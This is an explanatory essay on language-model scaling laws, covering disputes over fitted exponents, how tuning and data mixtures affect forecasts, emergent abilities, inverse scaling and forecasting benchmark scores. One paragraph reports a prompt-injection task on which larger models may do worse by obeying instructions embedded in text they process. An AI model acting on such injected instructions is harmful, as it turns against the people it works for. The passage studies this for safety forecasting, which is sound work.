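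The two teams disagree about how much of the difference came from parameter counting. Pearce and Song attribute most of it to counting and small scale. In Porian's experiments, counting moved the exponent by 0.13 to 0.17, and the warm-up moved it by a further 0.10. The disagreement comes partly from the starting point. Kaplan and colleagues first obtained 0.88, then 0.73 after adjusting for the effect of large updates. Pearce and Song explain only the adjusted figure, which leaves less of the difference for poor tuning to explain. Their simulation also included models far smaller than Porian's, where the omitted layers dominate the parameter count. The shares in a stepwise comparison can depend on the order of the steps, so neither team's figures show exactly how much each fault contributed.

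Porian and colleagues also found that two errors in Kaplan's method almost cancelled. Poor warm-up and tuning had raised the measured losses of the small models, while leaving the final layer out of the compute count had lowered their apparent compute. The resulting curve of loss against compute lay close to the fully corrected one. A developer could therefore have used Kaplan's method to forecast loss fairly well over that range and still have divided the compute badly, which complicates the use of successful forecasts as evidence.

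Their own correction might have favoured the answer they obtained, because they tuned each model for training on 20 tokens per parameter, which is about the ratio that Hoffmann's law recommends. They estimated from their existing runs that perfect tuning at other ratios would make little difference. They also trained one larger model, using about three times the highest compute in the fit, and its loss was in line with the predicted trend. This supports their corrected method, though only over a short extrapolation. All their experiments used much less compute than Hoffmann's largest runs.

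### Laws that others cannot reproduce

Pearce and Song could trace the fault because the two original papers described their methods in enough detail. But *(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025), a survey of more than 50 papers on scaling laws, found that many left out details needed to repeat the work. The papers also differed in formula, training set-up, evaluation and curve fitting, which can lead to significantly different conclusions. Li and colleagues varied these choices themselves, using both existing models and models they trained from scratch, and found that the fitted laws were fragile. Lourie and colleagues cite the survey as evidence that many laws are hard to reproduce, and that laws based on models with 100 million parameters or fewer are unreliable.

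A failed reproduction raises Duhem's problem again. The original law may be false, or the second team may have trained its models differently without knowing it. If the first team did not report its warm-up or its method of counting, nobody can tell which. Li and colleagues provide a checklist of details to report, but say no known procedure guarantees a good fit.

When researchers fit two formulas to the same runs, any difference in accuracy must come from the formulas or the way they were fitted, not from how the models were trained. *Skaling* (2026) compares the Chinchilla formula with a revised one in this way. On one large collection of runs, the revised formula cut the error in extrapolating to larger models by about two-thirds, though by only about 6 per cent for the most distant extrapolation. Some of the error here therefore comes from the Chinchilla formula itself, even if every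 model was properly trained.

### A law that appears only after tuning

Lourie and colleagues tested directly whether poor tuning can hide a scaling law. They trained models of 4 to 34 million parameters with randomly chosen settings, such as the learning rate and the number of tokens per update, and fitted a law to the best results at each size. They then compared the law with the best results of their entire search, including those for larger models.

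With 4 configurations per size, no law was visible. With 16, the points were still too noisy for a reliable estimate. With 64, a law was clear but extrapolated poorly, and it became accurate only with 256.

A short search affects small models most because fewer configurations work well for them. At 4 million parameters, 7.9 per cent of configurations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss, compared with 28.1 per cent at 134 million. With four random tries, the chance of finding at least one such configuration is 28 per cent for the smaller model and 73 per cent for the larger, so the measured losses depend more on luck than on model size.

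Some of the other results seem to conflict with Porian's. Lourie and colleagues found that the way of counting parameters made little difference, while learning-rate decay reduced the mean squared error between predicted and measured loss on the largest model by 98 per cent. Porian and colleagues found nearly the reverse, but they were studying how to divide compute, whereas Lourie and colleagues were forecasting loss. An auxiliary hypothesis that is harmless for one use of a scaling law can make another fail, so a developer needs to check it for each use.

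### Diagnosis or excuse?

Lourie and colleagues conclude that if no law appears, there is probably something wrong with the settings, the model or the code. Porian and colleagues similarly suggest that a predictable trend in loss is a sign of good tuning. If this rule were the only check, no evidence could count against the law. A team could keep tuning until a smooth curve appeared, then report that the law had held. This is a biasing selection effect in Mayo's sense, because the team stops searching only when the results fit the law.

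The experiment with 4 to 256 configurations provides better evidence. With learning-rate decay and the full search, the law's typical error at 268 million parameters was about 0.004 bits per character. If small models did not follow a scaling law, we would not expect a longer search to produce one that also forecast a larger model. This is strong evidence that poor tuning was to blame for the missing law in these models, but it does not show that tuning is to blame whenever a law is missing.

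To tell whether the law or the tuning is at fault, a team needs evidence about tuning that does not depend on the law. A test from Lourie and colleagues provides some. Near the best settings, loss rises in every direction roughly like the sides of a bowl. If researchers choose settings at random, this shape determines how the lowest losses should be distributed. Ignoring noise, the share of runs within a distance y of the best possible loss is proportional to y^(γ/2), where γ is the number of settings, or combinations of settings, that substantially affect the loss. If γ is 2, halving y should halve the share of runs. When the lowest losses do not follow the expected distribution, the search has probably missed the best settings.

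The test needs runs at only one model size, so a model can pass it even if the scaling law is false. If a team's models pass at every size and the team still finds no law, it can't plausibly blame the tuning. The problem could still be the law, the model's design or the code.

But passing the test does not prove that the tuning was good. The expected distribution has four adjustable constants, and the researchers also choose how many of the best runs to include. Lourie and colleagues included between 3 and 50 per cent, depending on the model's size, its design and how long it had trained. A search could also find the best settings in one region and miss better ones elsewhere.

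Their comparison of pre-norm and post-norm transformers shows how hard it is to apply the rule consistently. For post-norm, they tried 511 configurations at 4 million parameters and 512 at 34 million. Based on plots of the test at these two sizes, they concluded that the tuning was good. The law fitted to these sizes then forecast the 134-million-parameter models less well than the pre-norm law did, and they suggested that further tuning might help. They may be right, since they had tried only 128 configurations at the largest size, and the share of runs they used for the test would be only 9 to 13 of these. But the comparison does not rule out that post-norm models follow the formula less closely.

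More tuning at the largest size could help show whether poor tuning caused the failure. A longer search can only lower the best loss found, so poor tuning at that size can explain a loss above the forecast but not one below it. If trying another 400 configurations barely lowered a high loss, poor tuning would become a less plausible explanation.

### How philosophers divide the blame

Popper handled Duhem's problem partly by deciding what to take for granted. As Rubin explains, he counted auxiliary hypotheses as background knowledge, which scientists accept provisionally. A developer could similarly decide before a run to treat the training as sound unless the logs show a fault. A missed prediction would then count against the scaling law. Deciding in advance prevents excuses afterwards, but the training could still be faulty.

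Mayo proposes testing the auxiliary hypotheses one at a time, each with a test that would probably reveal its particular fault. Porian's study follows this pattern, and it found that learning-rate decay was mostly not to blame. Rubin cites an objection from Bandyopadhyay and colleagues that a theory made up of many local claims becomes less probable as claims are added. If four independent claims are each 95 per cent probable, the chance that all four are true is only 81 per cent. Mayo can reply that severity instead measures how likely the tests are to catch a false claim. If each test would miss its fault 5 per cent of the time, an argument with any false claim has at most a 5 per cent chance of passing all four tests. Both calculations are correct, but a developer deciding whether to rely on a forecast should still consider the 81 per cent chance that all four claims are true.

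Piecemeal testing is practical for small models, which researchers can train hundreds of times, but much less so at the scale of the target. Porian and colleagues note that the faults they found may fade as models grow, because the final layer becomes a negligible part of the model and a fixed warm-up becomes short enough. Other faults may appear only in large runs, such as the numerical error that Marin found in a calculation spread over several processors.

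Hempel's account of provisos explains why "properly-trained" is hard to replace with a list of conditions, since nobody can name every disturbing factor in advance. Kaplan and colleagues, for example, would have had little reason to list a warm-up of 1.6 billion tokens as a threat to their exponent. Researchers can check the proviso for each run, but if they find nothing wrong, they still have to decide how to divide the blame.

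The philosopher Imre Lakatos was more tolerant of scientists who protect a law. He thought they could change the auxiliary hypotheses around a central theory as long as the changes led to new predictions, some of which came true. He called a series of such changes progressive, and a series that only explained away failures degenerating. When Uranus strayed from its predicted orbit, astronomers blamed an unseen planet and in 1846 found Neptune. They later blamed another unseen planet for the irregularity in Mercury's orbit, but nobody found it, and Newton's theory turned out to be at fault.

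By this standard, Porian's repairs were progressive. The team tuned its settings on RefinedWeb alone, and the same settings also brought the exponent close to 0.5 on OpenWebText2. The proposal that post-norm needs more tuning cannot yet be called progressive, because nobody has reported runs with the extra tuning. Lakatos set no time limit for a repair to succeed, which is a serious drawback for a developer who has to decide about the next model within months.

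Bayesians divide the blame according to how probable each assumption was before the miss. Jon Dorling showed in 1979 that this can be very uneven. In his reconstruction of a nineteenth-century discrepancy in the Moon's motion, belief in Newton's theory barely changed, while belief that tidal friction was negligible collapsed. Michael Strevens (2001) gave a simple formula for cases in which a failed prediction matters only because it shows that the hypothesis and the auxiliary are not both true. If h is the prior probability of the law, t is the prior probability that the training was sound, and the two are independent, the probability of the law after a miss is

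h(1 − t) / (1 − ht)

The table assumes that the developer was 90 per cent sure of the law beforehand.

| Prior probability that training was sound | Probability of the law after a miss | Probability that training was sound after a miss |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 73% | 19% |
| 90% | 47% | 47% |
| 98% | 15% | 83% |

The more thoroughly a developer has checked the training, the more a missed forecast counts against the scaling law. Independent checks such as Lourie's therefore matter, even though they give no direct evidence about the law. The formula also shows how two reasonable people can respond to the same miss in opposite ways. It leaves out the size and direction of the miss, which Dorling's fuller calculation can include. A loss far above the forecast, with sudden jumps in the training record, is stronger evidence of a bad run than a small, steady excess.

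A developer that blames the training for a failed forecast can keep its scaling law, but the forecast was still wrong. In the first row of the table, the developer was 90 per cent sure of the law and 70 per cent sure of the training before the run began, so the probability that both assumptions were true was only 63 per cent. A safety team preparing for the next model has to plan around the 63 per cent, because it will have to test the model the developer actually trains.

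## Why can loss fall as predicted while task performance does not follow?

Suppose the developer's target model reaches a loss of 2.13, exactly as forecast, but solves 35 per cent of the programming problems instead of the predicted 51. The loss forecast was correct, so the error came from predicting the score from the loss, which is the subject of premise 3 of the original argument.

The step from loss to task performance has two parts. The first is from loss on ordinary text to the probability the model gives to the right answer in a test. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) write this probability as exp(−ℓ), where ℓ is the model's loss on the answer given the question. They point out that ℓ differs from the training loss, which is an average over every token of every document. If the training text contains nothing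 like the question, ℓ may also depend on other factors, such as model size. The second part is the scoring rule, which turns probabilities into marks.

### All-or-nothing scoring

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. The paper concluded that extrapolating the performance of smaller models is not enough to predict such abilities. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that the apparent jumps in ability came from the way researchers scored the answers.

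Many tests use exact match, which marks an answer correct only if every token is correct. If a model gets each token right with the same probability p, given that the earlier ones were right, it gets a ten-token answer right with probability p¹⁰.

| Probability of each token being right | Loss per answer token | Exact answers | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.1% | 5.0 |
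| 0.65 | 0.43 | 1.3% | 3.5 |
| 0.80 | 0.22 | 11% | 2.0 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 60% | 0.5 |

The number of wrong tokens falls by the same amount from each row to the next, while the share of exact answers stays near zero and then rises sharply. A developer who measured only the models at 0.65 and 0.80 and fitted a straight line to score against loss would forecast 19 per cent for the model at 0.95.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo tested this explanation on the arithmetic answers of GPT-3 models. When they scored each answer by how many tokens would have to change to make it correct, instead of by exact match, performance improved smoothly. They also used larger test sets. On a test of only 100 questions, a model that gets one answer in a thousand right will usually score zero and appear to have no ability.

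*From Approximation to Emergence*, a 2026 book on deep learning theory, gives a more general version of the argument. Suppose a model's underlying score on a problem is z = a log s + b, where s is its scale, and its mark is 1 if z is above some threshold and 0 otherwise. The score grows steadily with scale, but the mark switches from 0 to 1 at a single scale. The average mark therefore rises gradually on a test whose problems have widely spread thresholds and jumps on one whose problems have similar thresholds.

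*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) objects that people often care about the all-or-nothing score. A program with one wrong line may be useless. Many tasks, including code generation, also have no obvious smoother measure. The paper adds that researchers may find the smooth measure only after they have seen the jump, too late to help forecast it.

A developer who can forecast the loss on the answers can also forecast an exact-match score. They can work out p, the probability that the model gets each token right, and raise it to the power of the number of tokens in the answer. But long answers magnify any error in p. With answers of 100 tokens, a model with p = 0.98 gets 13 per cent right and one with p = 0.99 gets 37 per cent, so the developer would need to forecast p very precisely.

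### Wrong answers in multiple-choice tests

In a multiple-choice test, the score also depends on the probabilities of the wrong answers. Schaeffer and colleagues showed this in their 2024 study of why task performance is hard to predict, which covered five families of models and twelve benchmarks. They followed the calculation of a score through these steps:

1. The model gives the right answer a log probability, measured against everything it could have written.
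2. Taking the exponential turns this into an ordinary probability.
3. Dividing by the total probability of all the options on offer gives the right answer's share.
4. The model gets the mark if the right answer's share is the largest.

The first two steps concern only the right answer, but from the third step onwards the wrong options matter too. If the right answer to a four-option question has a share of 0.4, the model is scored as correct when the other three have 0.2 each, but as incorrect when one of them has 0.6.

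The invented figures below show how a larger model can have a lower loss on the right answer and still do worse.

| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the right answer | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Loss on the right answer | 3.91 | 3.22 |
| Probability of the strongest wrong answer | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| Probability of each other wrong answer | 0.005 | 0.01 |
| Right answer's share of the four options | 0.50 | 0.33 |
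| Mark | 1 | 0 |

Loss could fall without task performance improving if the larger model has learned what kind of answer the question calls for but not which one is correct. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the probabilities of right and wrong answers usually rise together as compute grows. But for any given probability of the right answer, the probability of the wrong ones varied by several orders of magnitude.

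To measure the effect on forecasting, they took each question separately and calculated the correlation between training compute and the model's score on it. These are the results for ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions:

| Measure | Questions with a correlation above 0.75 |
|---|---|
| Log probability of the right answer | About 90% |
| Probability of the right answer | About 90% |
| Right answer's share of the options | About 40% |
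| Brier score | About the same as for the share |
| Accuracy | Lower still |

A measure that changes smoothly can be just as hard to forecast as one that jumps. The Brier score changes smoothly because it adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the correct ones. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo used it in 2023 to make apparent jumps disappear. The later study found that it does not restore the lost correlation, because it still depends on the probabilities the model gives to the wrong options.

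The last drop in the table, from the share to accuracy, is partly due to marking each question 0 or 1. In a family of eight models, a question that only the largest gets right has a rank correlation of just 0.58, even though the score never falls as the models get larger. This marking can't explain the fall from 90 to 40 per cent, because both measures there are continuous.

Averaging over many questions helps less than one might hope, because shifts in probability between wrong options need not cancel out across questions. The effect of each shift on the score depends on whether either wrong option was close to overtaking the right answer. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest fitting a separate trend to every option of every question, but they don't know whether such trends would extrapolate.

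### Tasks that stay at chance

Some scores stay flat over a wide range of losses. Du and colleagues trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on up to 3 trillion tokens of English and Chinese text, and tested them about every 43 billion tokens on 12 sets of questions. On eight of these, including trivia and reading comprehension, scores improved steadily from the start as loss fell. The other four were MMLU, a similar Chinese set called C-Eval, and English and Chinese versions of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. On these, the models did no better than guessing until their loss fell to about 2.2, after which their scores gradually rose.

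On a four-option test with a threshold at 2.2, the developer's three small models, whose losses were all above 2.7, would have scored about 25 per cent. Those results would fit a threshold at 2.2, one at 1.9 or none at all, so the developer could not use them to predict how the target would do at 2.13. Similarly, Du and colleagues trained 28 smaller models from scratch on up to 500 billion tokens, and all of them scored close to chance on the four harder sets.

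Du and colleagues also checked whether the threshold came from the scoring rule. On MMLU and C-Eval, they tried two continuous measures, the probability of the correct option and the Brier score. The probability stayed flat until the loss reached the threshold. The Brier score improved earlier, but they argue this was not a gain in ability. A model that always answers A with complete confidence averages a Brier score of 1.5 on four-option questions whose correct answers are evenly spread, while a model that gives each option 25 per cent scores 0.75. Neither has learned anything about which answers are right, so only scores below 0.75 count as progress.

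They applied the same reasoning to four tasks on which the 2023 paper used the Brier score to argue against emergence. If that paper divided each score by the number of options, only the largest model did better than guessing on these tasks. This is weaker evidence than their own experiment because they had to guess how the scores were calculated.

The MMLU result is hard to attribute to a small test. With 14,042 questions, the standard error of a score near 25 per cent is less than 0.4 points, so even a 2-point rise would have been clear. The evidence on GSM8K is weaker. Du and colleagues scored it only by exact match, and the models had to write out their reasoning before answering, so small improvements in each step might not have raised the score for a long time.

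### Are sudden gains real?

In an interview with Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), Schaeffer said, "The mirage of emergent abilities only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric." The 2023 paper was more cautious. According to *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025), it allowed that some discontinuities might be real and encouraged researchers to look for them inside the models. The 2025 study did so and found that several continuous measures of small models' output changed abruptly at the same time.

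The overview *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported cases but not all. That seems right on present evidence, since researchers have also seen sharp changes in continuous measures, in the loss on individual examples and in models' internal workings. It is still unclear which changes in behaviour reflect a change in the model's internal mechanism.

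Some of the best evidence for real jumps in ability comes from experiments that intervene on the mechanism. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) studies attention patterns, which determine the earlier tokens a model uses to predict the next one. Abilities appeared abruptly during training, when the model learned at least one attention pattern that the task required. When the researchers copied the learned patterns into an earlier version of a model, it could sometimes do the task. A scoring rule could not produce that result, because the researchers changed the model and kept the scoring the same.

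In these experiments, the time at which an ability appeared depended on the random numbers used to start training. Larger models acquired abilities more often and earlier. This helps explain how average scores can rise smoothly while individual models improve suddenly. Suppose that models with an ability score 80 per cent on a test, models without it score 25 per cent, and the share of models with the ability rises from 10 to 60 per cent as compute grows. The average score rises smoothly from 30.5 to 58 per cent, although each model scores either 25 or 80. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) reports both patterns, with gradual curves for whole populations of models and two separate clusters of scores for models that differ only in their random start.

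Even a perfect forecast of the average would miss the result of a single large run by 22 points if the model acquired the ability and by 33 points if it did not. Forecasting the probability that the model will have the ability would be more useful, but estimating that probability requires repeated runs of smaller models, possibly many.

### Inverse and U-shaped scaling

On some tasks, performance gets worse as loss falls. *Inverse Scaling* (2023), which reports the results of the Inverse Scaling Prize, suggests that one cause is a distractor task, an easier task that resembles the one the model is given. Suppose the question is which of two animals is not a mammal. A very small model guesses and gets half the questions right. A somewhat larger one knows which animals are mammals but overlooks the "not", so it does worse than chance. An even larger model may take the "not" into account and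 do well. Performance then follows a U shape as model size increases, even though loss falls throughout.

*Inverse Scaling* gives distractor tasks as a possible explanation for U-shaped results in PaLM, a family of Google models. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) found that performance on six of the prize's eleven tasks recovered in sufficiently large models. Performance on Hindsight Neglect also recovered with GPT-4. On those six tasks, the initial decline was a poor guide to how larger models would perform. But the other five tasks showed no recovery, so it can't be assumed in general.

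Performance can also improve with scale and then decline, as it did on a task about prompt injection, in which the text a model is processing contains an instruction it should not follow. *Inverse Scaling* considers performance on this kind of task likely to keep getting worse. A model that is better at predicting text may also be better at recognising an instruction and continuing as if it should be obeyed. Low loss does not prevent this, because loss measures how well a model predicts text, and a model can accurately predict a harmful continuation.

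The shape of the trend also depends on the prompt. When researchers added a single worked example, the trend on every inverse-scaling task became U-shaped or flat. When they also had the models write out intermediate steps, performance on many of the U-shaped tasks improved steadily with scale. Changing the prompt did not change the models' losses on ordinary text, so anyone who claims that loss determines performance has to specify the prompt as well as the task.

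Opposite trends can also hide each other. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that combining easy and hard questions can create an apparent threshold. The invented scores below show one way this could happen.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy half of the test | 30% | 40% | 50% | 60% |
| Hard half of the test | 20% | 10% | 20% | 40% |
| Whole test | 25% | 25% | 35% | 50% |

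Someone who saw only the whole-test scores would think nothing had changed between the first two models. Separate scores for the two halves would have shown that the model was already improving on the easier half, and that the decline on the hard half offset this improvement in the overall score.

### Changed training data

All the mechanisms described so far can operate when every model learns from the same kind of text. Two models with the same loss may also perform very differently on tasks if they learn from different kinds of text.

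In *Capability Salience Vector* (2025), Ge, Xing and colleagues trained two series of models with the same design and the same text sources, including web pages, code and mathematics, but mixed the sources in different proportions. At equal compute, the two series scored differently on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, and BBH, a set of hard reasoning tasks. The researchers also found that publicly available models with the same loss on a common set of test material could score differently on MMLU and BBH.

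Ge and colleagues attribute the mismatch between loss and task performance to the way loss is averaged. Every token counts equally, though only some matter for a particular ability, so the average can hide a weakness in that ability. They therefore give each token a weight, learned from models with known task scores, and use an S-shaped curve to convert the weighted loss into a score. On six benchmarks, the mean squared error was around 0.001, a typical error of about 3 percentage points. The method is promising for familiar tasks, but a developer cannot learn the weights for an ability that no model has yet shown.

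The most thorough study of the effect of data is by Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*. They used more than 6,000 checkpoints, which are copies of models saved at different points in training. They related each model's loss on general text, Lₓ, to its loss on the correct answers to test questions, L_y:

L_y = K(Lₓ − Eₓ)^κ + E_y

Eₓ and E_y are the irreducible losses on the two kinds of text, and K and κ are fitted constants. If a change to the training method does not change the curve, models trained with the old and new methods that have the same loss on general text will also have the same loss on the answers.

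The researchers changed one aspect of training at a time. Model size, the length of passage a model could process, and the settings of the training algorithm had almost no effect on the curve. Changing the tokenizer, which divides text into tokens, usually made only a small difference. So did replacing Llama, a transformer, with Mamba, which has a very different design. Changing the training text moved the curve substantially. Even removing duplicates from one collection of text shifted it slightly.

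Their comparison of models with about 420 million parameters, each trained on about 8 billion tokens, shows how large the effect is. FineWeb-Edu contains educational web pages, C4 contains general web pages, and Pile UC contains text from mixed sources, excluding copyrighted material.

| Model | Training text | Average loss on general text | Average loss on test answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba | FineWeb-Edu | 3.63 | 3.88 |
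| Llama | FineWeb-Edu | 3.58 | 4.04 |
| Mamba | C4 | 3.61 | 4.75 |
| Llama | C4 | 3.58 | 4.78 |
| Mamba | Pile UC | 3.41 | 4.70 |
| Llama | Pile UC | 3.41 | 4.68 |

The two Llama models, one trained on FineWeb-Edu and the other on C4, have the same loss on general text, but their losses on the test answers differ by 0.74. The models trained on Pile UC have the lowest loss on general text but do much worse on the answers than those trained on FineWeb-Edu. A developer who compared these datasets by loss on general text would have chosen the wrong one for these tests.

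The match between designs is good but not perfect. On FineWeb-Edu, Llama had a slightly lower loss than Mamba on general text, but its loss on the answers was 0.16 higher. Some publicly available models also deviated from the expected curve. Mayilvahanan and colleagues suspect this was because those models used the same parameters for their first and last layers, but they did not test this.

### The case that loss is enough

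These results are also the best argument for relying on loss. As long as the data stay the same, many differences between models seem not to change how loss relates to task scores. In Du's experiments, models of different sizes, trained on different amounts of text, had the same scores when they had the same loss. Their scores did not fall on one curve when plotted against compute. Most published results for LLaMA models with 7 to 65 billion parameters also followed a single trend against loss. Mayilvahanan's study extends the pattern to models with quite different designs.

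Lourie and colleagues rely on this pattern, which they call the perplexity–capability correspondence. (Perplexity is the exponential of loss, so equal perplexity means equal loss.) They argue that if a new design reaches every loss with less compute, it also reaches every capability with less compute. A researcher can then improve the design without knowing which capabilities will appear at which loss. The argument is strong because it works even for tasks with thresholds or U-shaped trends. The better design still needs less compute to reach the score that goes with a loss of 2.13, whatever that score is.

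They tested whether loss tracks task performance by plotting accuracy against loss for several tasks, and found that pre-norm and post-norm transformers followed a common trend. But they had to choose tasks on which small models already do better than chance, such as the easier ARC questions. The test therefore provides little evidence about harder tasks, on which the two designs might cross a threshold at different losses.

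Mayilvahanan's evidence has a similar gap because the study measured loss on the correct answer, not accuracy. Mamba's loss on the ARC-Challenge answers followed the fitted curve closely, though its accuracy never rose above chance. Accuracy also depends on the wrong options, so two models could match on one measure and differ on the other. Du and colleagues measured accuracy, but their own models all had the same design. The combined evidence makes the correspondence plausible, though nobody has tested it for every design and task to which Lourie's argument would apply.

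Random initialization may also cause exceptions to the relationship between loss and task performance. If two runs of the same model finish with nearly equal losses but only one has learned an attention pattern that a task requires, average loss cannot determine performance on that task. The relationship may still hold on average over many runs or many tasks.

### When developers change their data

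Lourie and colleagues state that the correspondence between loss and task performance fails if the data change, and they limit their method to research that improves a model while keeping its data fixed. Developers rarely keep the data fixed from one generation of models to the next. They filter web pages more strictly, add code or mathematics, or replace a source with a better one. They often do this to get better task performance at the same loss, and if they succeed, the old relation between loss and score no longer applies.

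The old and new losses may not be comparable. Du and colleagues warn that training losses on different collections of text cannot be compared directly, so other developers cannot use their threshold of 2.2 as a constant. Measuring every model on one public set of text would make the losses comparable, but it would not make loss a reliable predictor of task performance, since the models in the table above differed on the test answers even when they had the same average loss on common texts.

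A developer can restore the condition by training a new series of small models on the new mixture. This costs more, and the developer has to settle the mixture before making the forecast. Keeping the mixture the same at a larger scale can also be hard. If text grows with the square root of compute, as Hoffmann and colleagues recommend, a target model with 1,000 times the compute needs about 32 times as much text. Small models trained on 10 billion tokens might use only the best pages from a source that contains 100 billion tokens. The target model would need 316 billion, so the developer would have to repeat pages or add others, and the small models' results would then come from a different kind of training than the target's.

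Post-training changes the data as well, and can raise scores without any improvement in loss on ordinary text.

### Determined by loss but not forecast

Even if loss corresponds perfectly to performance, a developer may still be unable to forecast the target model's score. A perfect correspondence means that some function f gives the score at each loss, whatever the model's size or design. But to forecast the target's score, the developer has to know the value of f at a loss that no model has reached.

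Du's results illustrate the difference. Models of three sizes followed the same curve of MMLU score against loss, so loss closely determined their scores. But someone who had seen only the flat part of the curve, at losses above 2.2, could not have known where scores would start to rise or how steeply. Du and colleagues conclude that extrapolating from models with higher loss cannot predict all abilities, and add that there is no guarantee of new thresholds at larger scales.

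An engineer choosing between two designs can rely on the correspondence knowing only that both share the same f, but a safety team needs the value of f(2.13). The record of task performance forecasts should therefore be judged separately from the record of loss forecasts.

Even if task performance depends on loss and not on model size, a developer who has divided the target model's compute between parameters and training tokens in the best way cannot save compute by training a smaller model to the same loss and testing that instead. The best division is the one that reaches a given loss with the least compute. With DeepMind's Chinchilla constants, a model with 1 billion parameters would need about 14 trillion tokens to reach a loss of 2.13. That takes about seven times the compute needed by a model of the best size, which has about 5.5 billion parameters.

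Developers can also use the method to forecast a smaller model's scores from a larger model's. They sometimes train a small model on far more text than the Chinchilla rule recommends, because small models are cheaper to run. A developer planning the 1-billion-parameter model could first train the larger one on the same kind of text, with about a seventh of the compute, and use its scores as a forecast.

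## How well have forecasts of task performance done on larger models?

Researchers have tested forecasts of task performance by fitting curves to small models' results and comparing the forecasts with the scores of larger models left out of the fit. On some familiar multiple-choice tests, the forecasts came within 2 percentage points of the actual scores. On others, the same methods were far off. Researchers also often chose the tasks after seeing how some of the models had done on them.

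### Forecasting loss first, then the score

A two-stage forecast follows premises 2 and 3 of the original argument. Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, trained 104 models with between 11 million and 6.9 billion parameters on three collections of web text. Their method has three steps:

1. Fit a curve that gives loss from compute, C, and the number of training tokens per parameter, M: L(C, M) = E + (aM^η + bM^(−η))C^(−η)
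2. Fit a curve that gives the share of wrong answers from loss: Err(L) = ε − k × e^(−γL)
3. Put the target's predicted loss from step 1 into the curve from step 2.

E is the irreducible loss, and ε is the error rate that very weak models approach. Including M lets the law cover models trained on far more text than the Chinchilla rule recommends.

They fitted step 1 to five models with up to 411 million parameters, and added a model with 1.4 billion for step 2. Their largest target had 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on 138 billion tokens. Training it took about 280 times as much compute as the largest run in step 1, and 24 times as much as the largest run in step 2. The table gives the errors as percentages of the actual share of wrong answers.

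| Training text | ARC-Easy | LAMBADA | OpenBookQA | HellaSwag | Average over 17 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 29.0% | 15.0% | 16.8% | 79.6% | 0.14% |
| RedPajama | 5.2% | 14.4% | 8.4% | 25.7% | 0.05% |
| RefinedWeb | 26.1% | 16.6% | 1.9% | 82.0% | 2.94% |

The forecasts of the average were very good. The 0.05 per cent error was probably partly luck, but even an error of 2.94 per cent is only about 1.5 percentage points if the model gets half the questions wrong. The forecasts for single tasks were much worse. If a model actually got 35 per cent of the HellaSwag questions wrong, an error of 80 per cent would mean a forecast of 63 or 7 per cent.

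Part of the reason may be that step 2 fits three constants to only six models. Averaging over 17 tasks removes much of the noise in each model's score, but a safety team usually needs to know about one task. Even the forecast of the average depended on including a fairly large model. When Gadre and colleagues left out the 1.4-billion-parameter model, the error for RedPajama rose from 0.05 to 10.64 per cent, although they could still forecast the target's loss to within 0.7 per cent from the smaller models alone.

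The researchers began with 46 tasks and kept the 17 on which at least one model with 154 million parameters scored 10 points above chance. A developer could apply this rule before training the larger model, since it uses only small models' results, but it removes every task that small models cannot yet do. The researchers report that their results for average performance still held when they added tasks close to chance, such as MMLU. This offers limited reassurance, because a score that stays at chance is easy to forecast until it starts to rise.

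### Model ladders

Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, set out to forecast individual tasks. Their "ladder" consists of 16 models in four sizes, from 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters. They trained each size on 1, 2, 5 and 10 times the amount of text that the Chinchilla rule recommends. For the first stage, they applied the Chinchilla formula to the loss on the correct answers instead of the loss on general text. For the second, they used an S-shaped curve:

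Acc(L) = a / (1 + e^(−k(L − L₀))) + b

Acc is the score, L₀ is the loss at the midpoint of the S-shaped curve, and a, b and k are fitted constants. Bhagia and colleagues fitted the curve to about 1,400 checkpoints, and added an artificial point with a loss of 0 and a score of 100 per cent to keep the fit reasonable on hard tasks. The S-shaped step came from Meta's report *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), which they say used two stages to forecast a single benchmark, ARC-Challenge.

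The targets were two OLMo 2 models, one with 7 billion parameters trained on about 4 trillion tokens, and the other with 13 billion parameters trained on 5 trillion. Training them took about 80 and 200 times the compute of the largest ladder run, respectively. The table gives the error as a percentage of the actual score.

| Task | 7-billion-parameter target | 13-billion-parameter target |
|---|---|---|
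| PIQA | 1.0% | 1.1% |
| MMLU | 1.3% | 0.7% |
| HellaSwag | 1.4% | 2.5% |
| Social IQa | 2.0% | 2.7% |
| CommonsenseQA | 4.2% | 4.7% |
| ARC-Easy | 9.4% | 11.4% |
| OpenBookQA | 10.6% | 7.8% |
| ARC-Challenge | 16.9% | 17.5% |

The average error was 3.8 points for the smaller target and 4.2 for the larger. On the first four tasks in the table, it was under 2 points for both. On the two ARC tasks, the forecasts were too low. For example, forecasting 50 for a score of 60 would be a 17 per cent underestimate. The team also applied the ladder to a model with 32 billion parameters, which used nearly 600 times the compute of the largest ladder run. The errors were larger for this model, and the same tasks tended to be hard to forecast.

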